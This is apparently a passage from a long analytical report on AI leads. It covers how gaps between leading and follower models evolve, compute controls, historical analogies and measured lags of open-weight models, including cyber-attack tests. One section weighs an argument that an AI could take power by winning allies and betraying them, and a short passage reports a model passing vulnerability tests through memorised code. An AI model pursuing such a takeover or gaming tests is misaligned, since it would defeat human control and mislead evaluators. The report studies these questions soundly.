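n = ln(q) / ln(1 − ε) ≈ −ln(q) / ε

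A model with an error rate of 1% per step has about a 50% chance of finishing a 69-step task. Halving the error rate to 0.5% raises its success rate on a single step only from 99% to 99.5%, which few users would notice, but it doubles the length of task the model can finish half the time, to 138 steps. On a 100-step task, the model's chance of success rises from 37% to 61%.

For short answers, the error rate is roughly proportional to avoidable loss, so we can also use the earlier table to compare the lengths of task the models can handle. When the gap in loss peaks, the fixed-budget model has 1.9 times as much avoidable loss as the leader's model, so the leader's can handle tasks 1.9 times as long. By year 10, both ratios are 7.2. The leader's advantage in task length has almost quadrupled, even though the gap in loss has more than halved.

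Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with data from METR, a research organisation that records how long tasks take skilled people and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. They extend METR's older trend, in which this length doubles every seven months, from GPT-4's release in March 2023. A fixed-budget model follows the same path at 55% of the speed. With the constants they publish, by early 2033 the leader's model would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person about seven working years, and the fixed-budget model on tasks that take less than two working weeks. On one-hour tasks, the leader's model would succeed 99.97% of the time and the fixed-budget model 97.4%. Fogelson and colleagues stress that such figures are stylised estimates, not forecasts.

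The formula is also only a rough guide. If errors fell only as fast as avoidable loss, the length of tasks the leader's models can finish would double about every 20 months, far more slowly than METR has measured. Other factors, such as reinforcement learning and better scaffolds, must be contributing, and rivals may or may not be able to copy these improvements. Steps in real work are also not independent. A model can correct mistakes it notices, but if it misunderstands the task at the start, it may get everything after that wrong.

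### Who benefits from better algorithms

Both papers assume that everybody gets the same benefit from better algorithms, which may be too generous to small developers. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without the main innovations of 2012 to 2023. Earlier research had put the total gain in efficiency over those years at 22,000-fold, but at small scale the team could account for less than 100-fold. Most of the remaining gain seems to come from innovations that help more as compute grows, above all the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The models were very small, so the figures for large ones are extrapolations. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, also raise the possibility that better algorithms help more at larger scale, but leave measuring the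 effect to future work.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that algorithmic progress at 10^16 FLOP might have been only twentyfold in a decade, or 1.35 times a year. If the fixed-budget developer progresses at this rate in the model while the leader stays at 2.8 times a year, the gap in loss peaks at 0.41 after 4.6 years, instead of at 0.20, and is still 0.30 in year 10. This assumption is pessimistic for the fixed-budget developer, because $1,000 buys much more than 10^16 FLOP. The lower rate makes convergence much slower, but it doesn't change which measures are meek, because the fixed-budget developer still improves exponentially.

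Leaders may also keep their best methods secret. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) used data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to separate the effect of training compute from progress shared by the whole field and from the advantages of particular developers. At the frontier, where training compute had grown almost 5,000-fold, it explained 80–90% of performance.

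Secrets mattered more for small models, where some developers got up to 61 times as much out of the same compute as others. This suggests that the leaders are ahead mainly because they spend more, as the MIT models assume, but also that a follower on a small budget cannot count on having the best training methods for that budget. Mertens and colleagues relied on outside estimates of compute for several leading proprietary models, and they left out reasoning models, which use much of their compute at inference.

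### Text, spending and the long run

The floor of 1.7 exists because the language model only has to predict human text. Reinforcement learning has no such floor, because a system rewarded for writing programs that run can go on improving after it has learned everything in its training text. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether their conclusion holds for models trained this way or on data they generate themselves. Developers now rely on reinforcement learning for much of their progress, so the floor is probably the mathematical model's weakest assumption.

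Even on ordinary text, models with similar average loss can differ in important ways. Very few tokens depend on arithmetic, so a model that learns to add may improve its loss only slightly. These differences matter more against an opponent who looks for the few situations that the weaker model handles badly.

Spending can't grow exponentially for long. A leader that began with $1,000 and multiplied its budget by 3.57 every year would reach about $110 trillion in year 20, roughly the yearly output of the whole world. Gundlach and colleagues found that stopping the growth after five years makes little difference to the gap in loss, because by then more spending barely reduces the leader's loss. It makes a greater difference when the lead is measured in time or task length. If the leader's budget stops growing in year 5, the other developer stays 4.7 years behind instead of falling further behind,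 and the tasks the leader's models can complete stay 2.7 times as long.

Real rivals also spend far more than $1,000. A company that always spends a tenth as much as the leader is only about ten months behind. The leader could handle tasks 1.4 times as long as that company could by the loss-based formula, or about 3 times as long by METR's older trend, if all of that trend came from compute. A measure can therefore be mighty without giving anyone a decisive advantage.

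Even a gap that eventually closes can last long enough to matter, for example to a country that expects a war in year 4. In the basic model, the gap in loss takes about nine years to fall to half its peak. It takes longer if loss responds more weakly to compute. With the exponent of 0.057 that Kaplan and colleagues estimated in 2020, the gap peaks after about nine years (Gundlach and colleagues say about ten) and takes 25 to fall by half. Later researchers attribute that low exponent partly to the small models Kaplan's team used, but more recent estimates still range from about 0.09 to 0.15. With an exponent of 0.093, the gap peaks after 5.6 years.

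### When only first place pays

Sometimes the size of the gap hardly matters. A government may give a whole contract to whichever model scores highest, even if the runner-up is almost as good. The leader could therefore win every contract even if the underlying ability is meek, meaning that the gap shrinks every year. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that their theory cannot describe such rewards, because the rewards depend on several developers' performance at once.

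Luck and differences in taste weaken this effect. If buyers judge models imperfectly, a tiny lead wins only slightly more than half of the contests. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models developers that invest to raise their win rate against each other. In this model, diminishing returns can make developers converge even though they are rewarded only for their performance relative to one another, provided that those who trail in some ability can still improve at it with fairly little investment.

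They also examined LM Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the rating gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, and the gap to the fiftieth shrank by 66%. These ratings have no upper limit, so a ceiling on the scores can't explain the convergence. Voters may still be unable to see differences that would matter in harder work.

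Customers on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, have not all moved to the winner. Their usage spread out between January 2025 and August 2026, and the effective number of developers rose to 2.7 times its initial level. But being close to the top seems to matter, since models within 150 points of the Arena leader handled 70% of the traffic that Raman and colleagues could match. Many developers near the top have large budgets of their own, so these figures are evidence about competition among well-funded companies and provide little evidence about what a developer on a fixed budget can do.

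### Compute controls and dangerous capabilities

Restricting a rival's access to chips has different effects in these cases. If the ability is meek, the restrictions delay the rival. Suppose they cut its compute to a tenth. At the growth rates in the first model, the rival reaches the same level about 10 months later if its spending keeps growing as fast as the leader's, and about 20 months later if its spending is flat.

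Some dangers depend only on whether a model reaches a fixed level of ability. Fogelson and colleagues give two examples: a model that can reliably guide a novice through key steps in making a biological or chemical weapon, and one that can reproduce a software vulnerability. Once a cheap model can do such things, it matters little that the leader's model does them better. Gundlach and colleagues call the time before that a "governance window", in which a few companies can study a dangerous ability and prepare safeguards. In their mathematical model, if the leader reaches an ability in year 5, the $1,000 developer gets it 4.7 years later, and better-funded developers much sooner.

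Rules that apply above a fixed amount of training compute would not cover models trained by latecomers. After ten years, $1,000 buys about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, thousands of times less than the 10^25 at which the European Union's rules for large models begin. But better algorithms make that training run as good as one of almost 10^26 FLOP at the start. In slides also titled *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Thompson points out that if small models become capable, poorer countries and cybercriminals both get better tools. If only large models are capable, a few companies or countries dominate, and protecting the weights from theft becomes crucial.

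Controls can preserve a lasting advantage where more ability always helps. An attacker's success may depend on how many targets it can attack at once, how quickly it can exploit a weakness, or how well it adapts to a defender who also uses AI. None of these has an obvious ceiling, and a rival with less compute could remain behind on all of them. The outcome also depends on the defender's progress, so a growing lead in one ability doesn't always mean a growing lead in the conflict.

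When only first place brings any reward, even a delay of a few months could leave a rival with nothing. But the controls would have to stay in force for every new contest, because a rival that is only slightly behind can take first place as soon as the controls lapse.

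## What earlier technological leads brought

Mathematical models can estimate how long a technological lead will last but not what its holder can do with it, so both sides appeal to history on that question. Sceptics cite the slow spread of steam power and electricity, and the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted four years and did not give the United States control of the world. On the other side, Daniel Kokotajlo cites three Spanish and Portuguese commanders of the early sixteenth century who beat far larger powers with small forces.

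### The nuclear monopoly

The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, and no other country had one until the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949. During those four years the Soviet Union did much that the American government opposed. It backed a communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948 and began blockading West Berlin that June. President Truman moved bombers to Britain as a warning, but he overcame the blockade by flying food and coal into the city.

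The American nuclear monopoly gave the United States a limited advantage. In the summer of 1947 it had only about a dozen bombs, and the Soviet army could have responded to an attack by overrunning western Europe. The monopoly is therefore poor evidence of what a government would do with a much larger advantage.

Leaders' choices mattered too. In 1946 the American government proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control, but Truman didn't try this. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that people with a decisive advantage might not use it because they don't want to gamble what they already have, follow moral rules that forbid it, are unsure of winning, or fear one another. He doubts that these reasons would restrain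 a superintelligent machine, which might always prefer more resources and have no aversion to risk.

Bostrom also compared when rival states acquired important technologies. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, and the United States followed within four months. The United States deployed missiles with several separately aimed warheads in 1970, about five years before the Soviet Union. Whether lags like these would be decisive in AI depends on how fast AI is improving at the time. The leading state may also misjudge the lag. American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most likely have an atomic bomb in 1953, but it tested one in 1949.

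### Who gains from a general-purpose technology

In the traditional account, great powers became dominant through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors", according to a summary by the political scientist Daniel Drezner quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*. If that is right, the country with the best language models is in a strong position.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a country gains most by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy, whoever invented it. Such a technology keeps improving, has uses in most industries, and brings its full benefits only after people have made many other changes to accommodate it.

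This last property makes adoption slow. Early factories drove all their machines from one steam engine, through shafts and belts. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) explains that replacing that engine with an electric motor saved very little. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the horsepower in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55% in 1919, but productivity didn't surge until the 1920s, some forty years after the dynamo and the light bulb.

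Rearranging thousands of factories takes many ordinary engineers, and a country with the best scientists in a field can still lack the people to apply their discoveries. Ding therefore gives most weight to what he calls skill infrastructure, the education and training that give a country more people who can apply the technology. In Britain's industrial revolution this included evening lectures at mechanics' institutes, and in the computer age it meant degrees in computer science.

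Ding tests the theory on three industrial revolutions, and Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) review and criticise his analysis in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. In the first, Britain pulled ahead because machinery spread through many trades. In the late nineteenth century, Germany had the most celebrated chemists, yet the United States overtook Britain as machine tools and interchangeable parts spread from one American industry to the next. In the 1980s, Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics and many observers expected Japan to overtake the United States. But computers spread more widely through the American economy, and the United States had a productivity boom in the 1990s.

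Japan is the most useful case, because a theory based on leading industries predicts the wrong result there. David Kang, one of the reviewers, has a simpler explanation: Japan had too few people. Its population was about half that of the United States by Ding's figures, so it needed about twice the output per person to match total American output. Ding replies that Japan came close in the early 1990s, with 85% of American output per person and 71% of total output.

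The two figures can't be based on the same prices, since half as many people, each producing 85% as much, would produce about 43% of the American total, not 71%. The 71% probably reflects the very strong yen of the time. Kang's objection therefore explains much of why Japan's economy never became the largest, but not why Japan also stayed behind in output per person.

Drezner objects that nobody can use the theory until it is clear which technologies are general-purpose. Ding answers that patents give an early sign, because researchers can count how many different fields use a technology's vocabulary. Two other reviewers, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, want to know in advance which kinds of training work, because otherwise anyone can look at a country that succeeded and declare its institutions good. Ding concedes that he doesn't specify which kinds work.

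In a podcast interview with ECIPE (2025), a Brussels research centre, he said that the book is about how technology raised Britain, assuming that technology was the driving force, and isn't meant to explain the whole of Britain's rise. The cases therefore can't show how much of a country's power came from technology.

Ding's theory supports a lasting advantage for the country that adopts a new technology most widely. The United States gained economic leadership in the second industrial revolution and has kept it for more than a century. Ding thinks it is better placed than China to adopt AI widely.

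### Electricity and armies

Ding and Dafoe recount that armed forces used electricity for searchlights, telephones, radio and the control of guns, although many people had expected it to produce a war-winning weapon. In 1911 an American magazine imagined the wars of 1950, with waves of electricity destroying everything in their path for hundreds of miles. The actual uses spread slowly. The British fleet had wireless telegraphs by 1900, but its network was still patchy in 1914, and the German air force didn't have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years, because senior officers feared losing authority aboard their own ships.

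Electricity also helped factories make more weapons. Britain had 154 aeroplanes when the First World War began and was building 30,000 a year by the end. Ding and Dafoe credit cheap electricity for such surges, though they don't separate its effect from the effects of government money and wartime orders.

A general-purpose technology might still help weaker militaries catch up. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), the political scientist Michael Horowitz wrote that AI is more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a weapon. He suggested that it might spread quickly and narrow the gaps between militaries if companies kept driving its development. Abiri (2025) goes further in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, arguing that AI leads vanish within months because AI is software with both civilian and military uses.

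Ding and Dafoe reply that an army can't electrify just by buying dynamos, because it also needs electricians, spare parts and suppliers, and most of these are in civilian industry. Russia jammed Japanese naval radio as early as 1904, but its output of electricity per person didn't reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930, and it imported critical parts. At Tannenberg in 1914, the Germans intercepted marching orders that the Russians had radioed unencrypted, and took about 100,000 prisoners.

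To check whether Russia was simply poor or badly organised, Ding and Dafoe also look at submarines, which need a smaller group of specialists. Russia kept much closer to Britain in submarines, and in 1912 it launched the first one able to lay mines. The comparison is clever but not conclusive, because the navy ran the submarines and it was the army that failed at Tannenberg, so the contrast may partly reflect differences between the two services. If the argument holds for AI, a country could copy a rival's model within months and still take years to use it equally well.

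### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Kokotajlo offers three conquests as evidence that someone could take over the world without first becoming stronger than everyone else combined, contrary to what some sceptics assume.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, or 600 according to Macmillan's textbook *Spanish Conquest in the New World*. The Aztec empire had several million people. Cortés took its emperor hostage, fled the capital during an uprising in 1520 and captured it in 1521. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and ambushed and seized the emperor Atahualpa, who, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, had some forty thousand men nearby. Pizarro took the Inca capital the next year. Between 1506 and 1513 Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese, seized ports around the Indian Ocean from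 opponents who sometimes had more cannon than he did.

Kokotajlo doesn't think better weapons were enough. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had trained them, given them all his equipment and left. The invaders also had experience that their opponents lacked. Pizarro probably learned from what Cortés had done, and the Portuguese had been capturing African ports for about a century. By analogy, an AI that was only somewhat better than its opponents at planning and persuasion might take power through people who followed its advice.

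The first difficulty is that the winning armies were large. At the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, so Spaniards were roughly 1% of the force. Kokotajlo accepts that diplomacy was central, but this means a huge coalition of the Aztecs' enemies defeated them, and the smallest partner then took control by breaking its treaties with the others. An imitator would need enemies who were just as divided and allies who failed to foresee the betrayal.

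Disease also helped the Spanish. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* gives smallpox as much credit for the fall of the Aztec capital as military resources and strategy. Kokotajlo answers that the epidemic reached the city only after Cortés had killed the emperor and fled, and that it struck Cortés's allies too. But the epidemic came between Cortés's defeat and his victory, so its timing doesn't settle the question in Kokotajlo's favour. The Incas were suffering from plague and civil war when Pizarro arrived.

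Disease played no part in Afonso's success. But Afonso wanted ports and left the great Asian empires in place. In 1513 he failed to take Aden, so the Red Sea trade route stayed open. The British East India Company, a private company, may be a better example. In 1757 it defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey after secretly winning over one of his generals, and it went on to control one of the richest regions in India.

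Kokotajlo denies picking only convenient cases. He argues that three such conquerors from one small part of Europe in one generation can hardly be a coincidence, and he had guessed that a third must exist before he found Afonso. But he was looking for successes. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés defeated in 1520, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Japan could not match the American warships that arrived in 1853, yet it stayed independent and defeated Russia in 1905.

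A single genuine case would prove that small forces occasionally conquer large ones, so these failures don't refute that claim. But they matter for estimating how likely such a conquest is, and nobody in this debate has counted the attempts. The shortage of cases is a bigger problem for Ding's claim, because he proposes a general pattern and has only three industrial revolutions in which to look for it. He partly makes up for this by statistically comparing how computers spread across a larger group of countries.

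### Electricity, a weapon or a workforce

The historical examples on each side apply to AI only if AI resembles the earlier technology in the ways that shaped its effects. Ding's conclusion depends on AI being like electricity, useful nearly everywhere but dependent on skilled people to reorganise work around it. Deep learning took off in about 2012, so on electricity's timetable its main economic effects would arrive in the 2050s. AI should spread faster, because the computers and networks it runs on already exist, whereas electrification had to wait for power stations and wiring. But offices and armies may be as slow to reorganise as factories were.

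The comparison with electrification also gives only limited support to the case for small, specialised models. Factories gained most from small motors fitted to individual machines, but those motors ran on cheap current from large central power stations.

The American nuclear monopoly of the 1940s is a good precedent only if AI is like a weapon, which has little effect until a government threatens to use it or does. A country that leads in AI will use it every day in research and industry, and might build up a large advantage without deciding to dominate anyone. America's restraint with its bombs is therefore better evidence about whether a leader would attack its rivals than about whether it would outgrow them.

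Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum trace the expectation of a decisive advantage to the idea that artificial general intelligence would automate most or all labour. This would undermine Ding's mechanism at its most important point, because AI that could do an engineer's job could help to install itself. Earlier technologies such as the dynamo couldn't do this, so people had to redesign the factories. In their review of Ding's book for Drezner and colleagues, Wei and Solingen ask whether this ability makes AI unique, but they don't answer the question.

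The comparison with the conquests requires an even closer resemblance. An AI in Cortés's position would have to make long-range plans, win allies and know when it could safely betray them, or do so for a small group of people. A network that recognises vehicles can do none of this and is more like a searchlight, which helps people find targets. A language model that can use tools and negotiate is a more plausible candidate, but it would also need opponents as divided as the Aztecs and their neighbours were.

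## How far behind the leading models the others are

The length of a lead in language models matters, and researchers can measure it more directly than for steam engines or radio. They choose a scale of capability and compare the dates on which a leading model and a follower reached the same score. The leaders are closed models, whose makers keep the weights private, and the followers are usually open-weight models, mostly Chinese. Most estimates from 2026 put the gap at three to eight months.

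*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the example of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot published on November 4, 2026. On an index compiled by Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. By December 3 no open-weight model had done better, so the lag had grown to 93 days just because 29 more days had passed. The lag is therefore shortest when measured on release day, and an average over every day of a period is usually longer.

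### Turning many tests into one score

No single test works as a scale for several years. The early models all score close to zero on a hard test, and the later ones all score close to 100% on an easy one. Epoch AI, a research organisation, therefore combines many tests in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Each model has a capability C, and each test has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

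score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

A program looks for the values of capability (C), difficulty (D) and slope (α) that best fit all the known scores at once. Suppose a test has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 142 would score 31%, one at 150 would score 50%, and one at 158 would score 69%. On a test with the same slope but a difficulty of 110, the models at 150 and 158 would score 98% and 99%, so the test would barely separate them. The models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as they have enough tests in common.

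The units are arbitrary. Epoch sets GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150, which puts the original GPT-4 of March 2023 at 126. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, uses a similar scale. A 400-point gain on that scale multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten (NIST, 2026), which would raise its chance of success from 50% to 91%, or from 91% to 99%.

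### Four months or six

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the leading models by an average of about three months, or 7 points on its index, since January 2023. For January to May 2026, it found an average gap of four months, or 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points. Open-weight models improved greatly over those three years, but they didn't get any closer to the leading models.

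The four-month figure depends on a generous rule for deciding when an open-weight model has caught up. For each day, Epoch takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch re-estimates them many times from randomly resampled test results. It counts the open-weight model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of these re-estimates. If Epoch required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag would be six months. Under that stricter rule, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 in April 2026, would not have caught up with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 five months earlier.

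The gap in points also looks like more than four months of progress. Epoch compares it to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Four months is a reasonable estimate of when the difference becomes too small to detect, but six is a better estimate of when a follower has caught up.

People often use these figures to measure China's position, which is a fair approximation. Some Chinese companies also keep models closed, but Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.1 in Epoch's table, below Kimi K2.6. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts China's best models six and a half months behind American ones across dozens of tests. American companies that publish their weights are further behind. Raschka found that Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind in December 2026.

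### Frequent changes at the top

The leading closed model changes often. GPT-4 led Epoch's index for a record length of time, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). But in Epoch AI's table, five models took first place between December 2025 and April 2026, and none of the first four kept it for more than eight weeks.

The margins were small. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed Gemini 3 Pro in December 2025 by 0.3 points, when the uncertainty range on each score was about ten points wide. Google was ahead again in February 2026 and OpenAI in March. A few American companies have in effect shared the lead, rather than each gaining an advantage and losing it in turn. None of them has shown the runaway lead that Anthropic predicted for the best companies of 2025 and 2026, but as a group they have stayed ahead of the open-weight developers throughout.

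### Longer lags on cyber tasks

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on computer attacks, and its results show how much the lag depends on the kind of task. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, covers GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as one from five months earlier.

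AISI also tested the models on attacks against simulated company networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, up to step 11. It then stalled, and on average it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been a leading model in cyber tasks even when it was new.

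This is some evidence that followers are further behind on long tasks than on short ones. AISI calls it weaker than the evidence from short tasks, because AISI has only a few simulated networks and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The networks also had no defenders.

Combining the two kinds of test, AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for the open-weight models of January to September 2025. The lag hasn't clearly kept shrinking with later models. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. It used a version of Epoch's index built only from cyber tests, which included about fifteen tests when Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* introduced it. AISI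 had warned that its own result didn't predict whether open-weight models would match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in joint tests by AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was well behind the leading American models at attacking software.

### Why the estimates disagree

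The same model can have very different lags. CAISI (2026) puts DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind across a range of subjects. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) puts GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind on the main Artificial Analysis index.

| Follower | Measured on | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks (AISI) | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Several subjects (CAISI) | 8 |
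| GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | 3.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks (AISI) | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks (AISI) | Just under 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Cyber index (Barry) | 6–7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis progress index (Raschka) | 2.1 at release, 3.1 a month later |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from public tests. Developers can tune a model to tests whose questions they have seen, and Epoch thinks open-weight developers do this more aggressively than closed ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large on private tests. It adds that private tests may overstate the gap a little, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through other companies' servers, and a badly configured server can make a model look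 worse than it is.

The estimated gap for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, depends heavily on the comparison. Raschka puts the model 71 days behind because it matched GPT-4o. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, Llama 3.1 405B was the first open model to match the original GPT-4, which was more than a year old by then.

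Memorised code can also inflate a model's test scores. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model had memorised in training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular had seen closed models do this too, and nobody has measured whether open or closed models gain more from it.

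Which model leads can depend on the test. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's own figures, in which GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at detecting vulnerabilities, just above Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8%. But on a test of building working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78%.

In October 2026, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence wrote that the best Chinese models were only 3% behind on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, down from 15% earlier in the year. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) gives scores of 81.1 for DeepSeek's best model and 83.4 for Anthropic's. Because both scores are high, the relative gap is larger when measured by points lost. DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 points, 14% more than the 16.6 lost by Anthropic's.

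In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro on the main Artificial Analysis index. In June the best closed and open models were only 9 points apart on that index, by yaroslavvb's figures, but Artificial Analysis changed the tests in between, which may account for part of the apparent doubling of the gap. The article also warned that the Chinese lag might grow to nine months if American restrictions on chips and distillation work. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) thinks that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models.

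Raschka's December figure of three months was measured on public tests. The newest estimates for cyber tasks are closer to six or seven months, and so is Epoch's September 2026 result on an unusual visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. About six months is probably the best single estimate for late 2026, though the gap is likely to be smaller on familiar tests and larger on long or new tasks.

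### From the data centre to the home computer

Downloading a model is easier than running it. Amazon's Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, so its weights alone take about 550 GB at 4 bits. The lag is longer for someone with one gaming graphics card. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an August 2025 finding that models small enough for such a card match the frontier within a year.

Epoch's later scores fit this. A 35-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 scored 144.9 in February 2026, a level that OpenAI's o3 had passed ten months earlier. Compressed to 4 bits each, its weights take 17.5 GB, which fits on a gaming card with 24 GB of memory. But Epoch tested a copy on a company's servers, and a compressed copy on a home computer might do somewhat worse. A drone's computer usually has less memory than a gaming card, so the lag for models that run on drones should be longer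 still.

### The falling price of a fixed ability

A buyer who doesn't need the best model saves a lot of money by waiting a few months. According to Epoch, DeepSeek-R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 in January 2025 at a thirtieth of the cost. AISI's tests allow a more careful comparison because they include both the price per token and the price per completed task.

Processing 100 million tokens in one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was therefore about 71 times cheaper per token than Opus 4.5. On the short tasks that both models always solved, it cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, so it was only 45 times cheaper. It presumably used more tokens to reach the same result. GLM-5.2 went the other way. It was 1.8 times cheaper than Opus 4.6 per token but 2.5 times cheaper per task. (AISI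 used advertised prices, and actual costs may differ.)

These are tasks that the cheap model never failed. On harder ones, the buyer also pays for failures:

cost per completed task = cost per attempt / chance of success

A model that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 5% of the time costs $20 per completed task, while one that costs $10 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time costs $12.50 and leaves the buyer far fewer failures to detect and discard. A lower price doesn't help if the cheap model can't finish the task at all. Low prices also may not last. The Bloomberg analyst describes a "brutal price war" in China and thinks the industry there could remain unprofitable until 2030, so investors may be subsidizing current prices.

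### What a lag in months leaves out

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Epoch says its estimate may be too low because the leading closed companies sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety or business reasons. Followers also have unreleased models, but they have more reason to release a good one quickly. Unreleased models matter most for the argument that AI will soon speed up AI research, because a company would use its best model for that work even if it hadn't released it.

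Even when the lag in time stays constant, the difference in what models can do can grow. Suppose the length of the tasks a model can finish doubles every four months, and the follower stays four months behind. If the leader's model can finish an eight-hour task today, the follower's can finish a four-hour one. A year later, the figures are 64 and 32 hours. The leader's model can still finish tasks only twice as long, but the difference has grown from half a working day to most of a working week.

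How much a lag of a few months matters depends on the work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the same programming jobs that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. Yet by Raschka's count, the lag at release was only slightly shorter for Kimi K3 (95 days) than for R1 (130 days). The main change was that a model three months behind the best had become good enough for many of these jobs.

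AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers can download something similar. Four to seven months may be enough for a well-run company to repair its software, but too short for a hospital with old equipment. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a large American lead so that American companies could slow AI development without China overtaking them. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that several people in Washington gave similar reasoning, but none had a clear answer when asked how large the lead would have to be.

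## The hardware needed to train, copy and run models

Whether a government can keep rivals behind by denying them chips depends on what the rivals need the chips for. Being the first to reach a level of capability takes an enormous amount of computing. Reaching the same level a year or two later takes much less, and copying an existing model can take even less. Running one copy of a finished model takes little computing, but running a million at once requires a data centre.

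### Reaching a capability first

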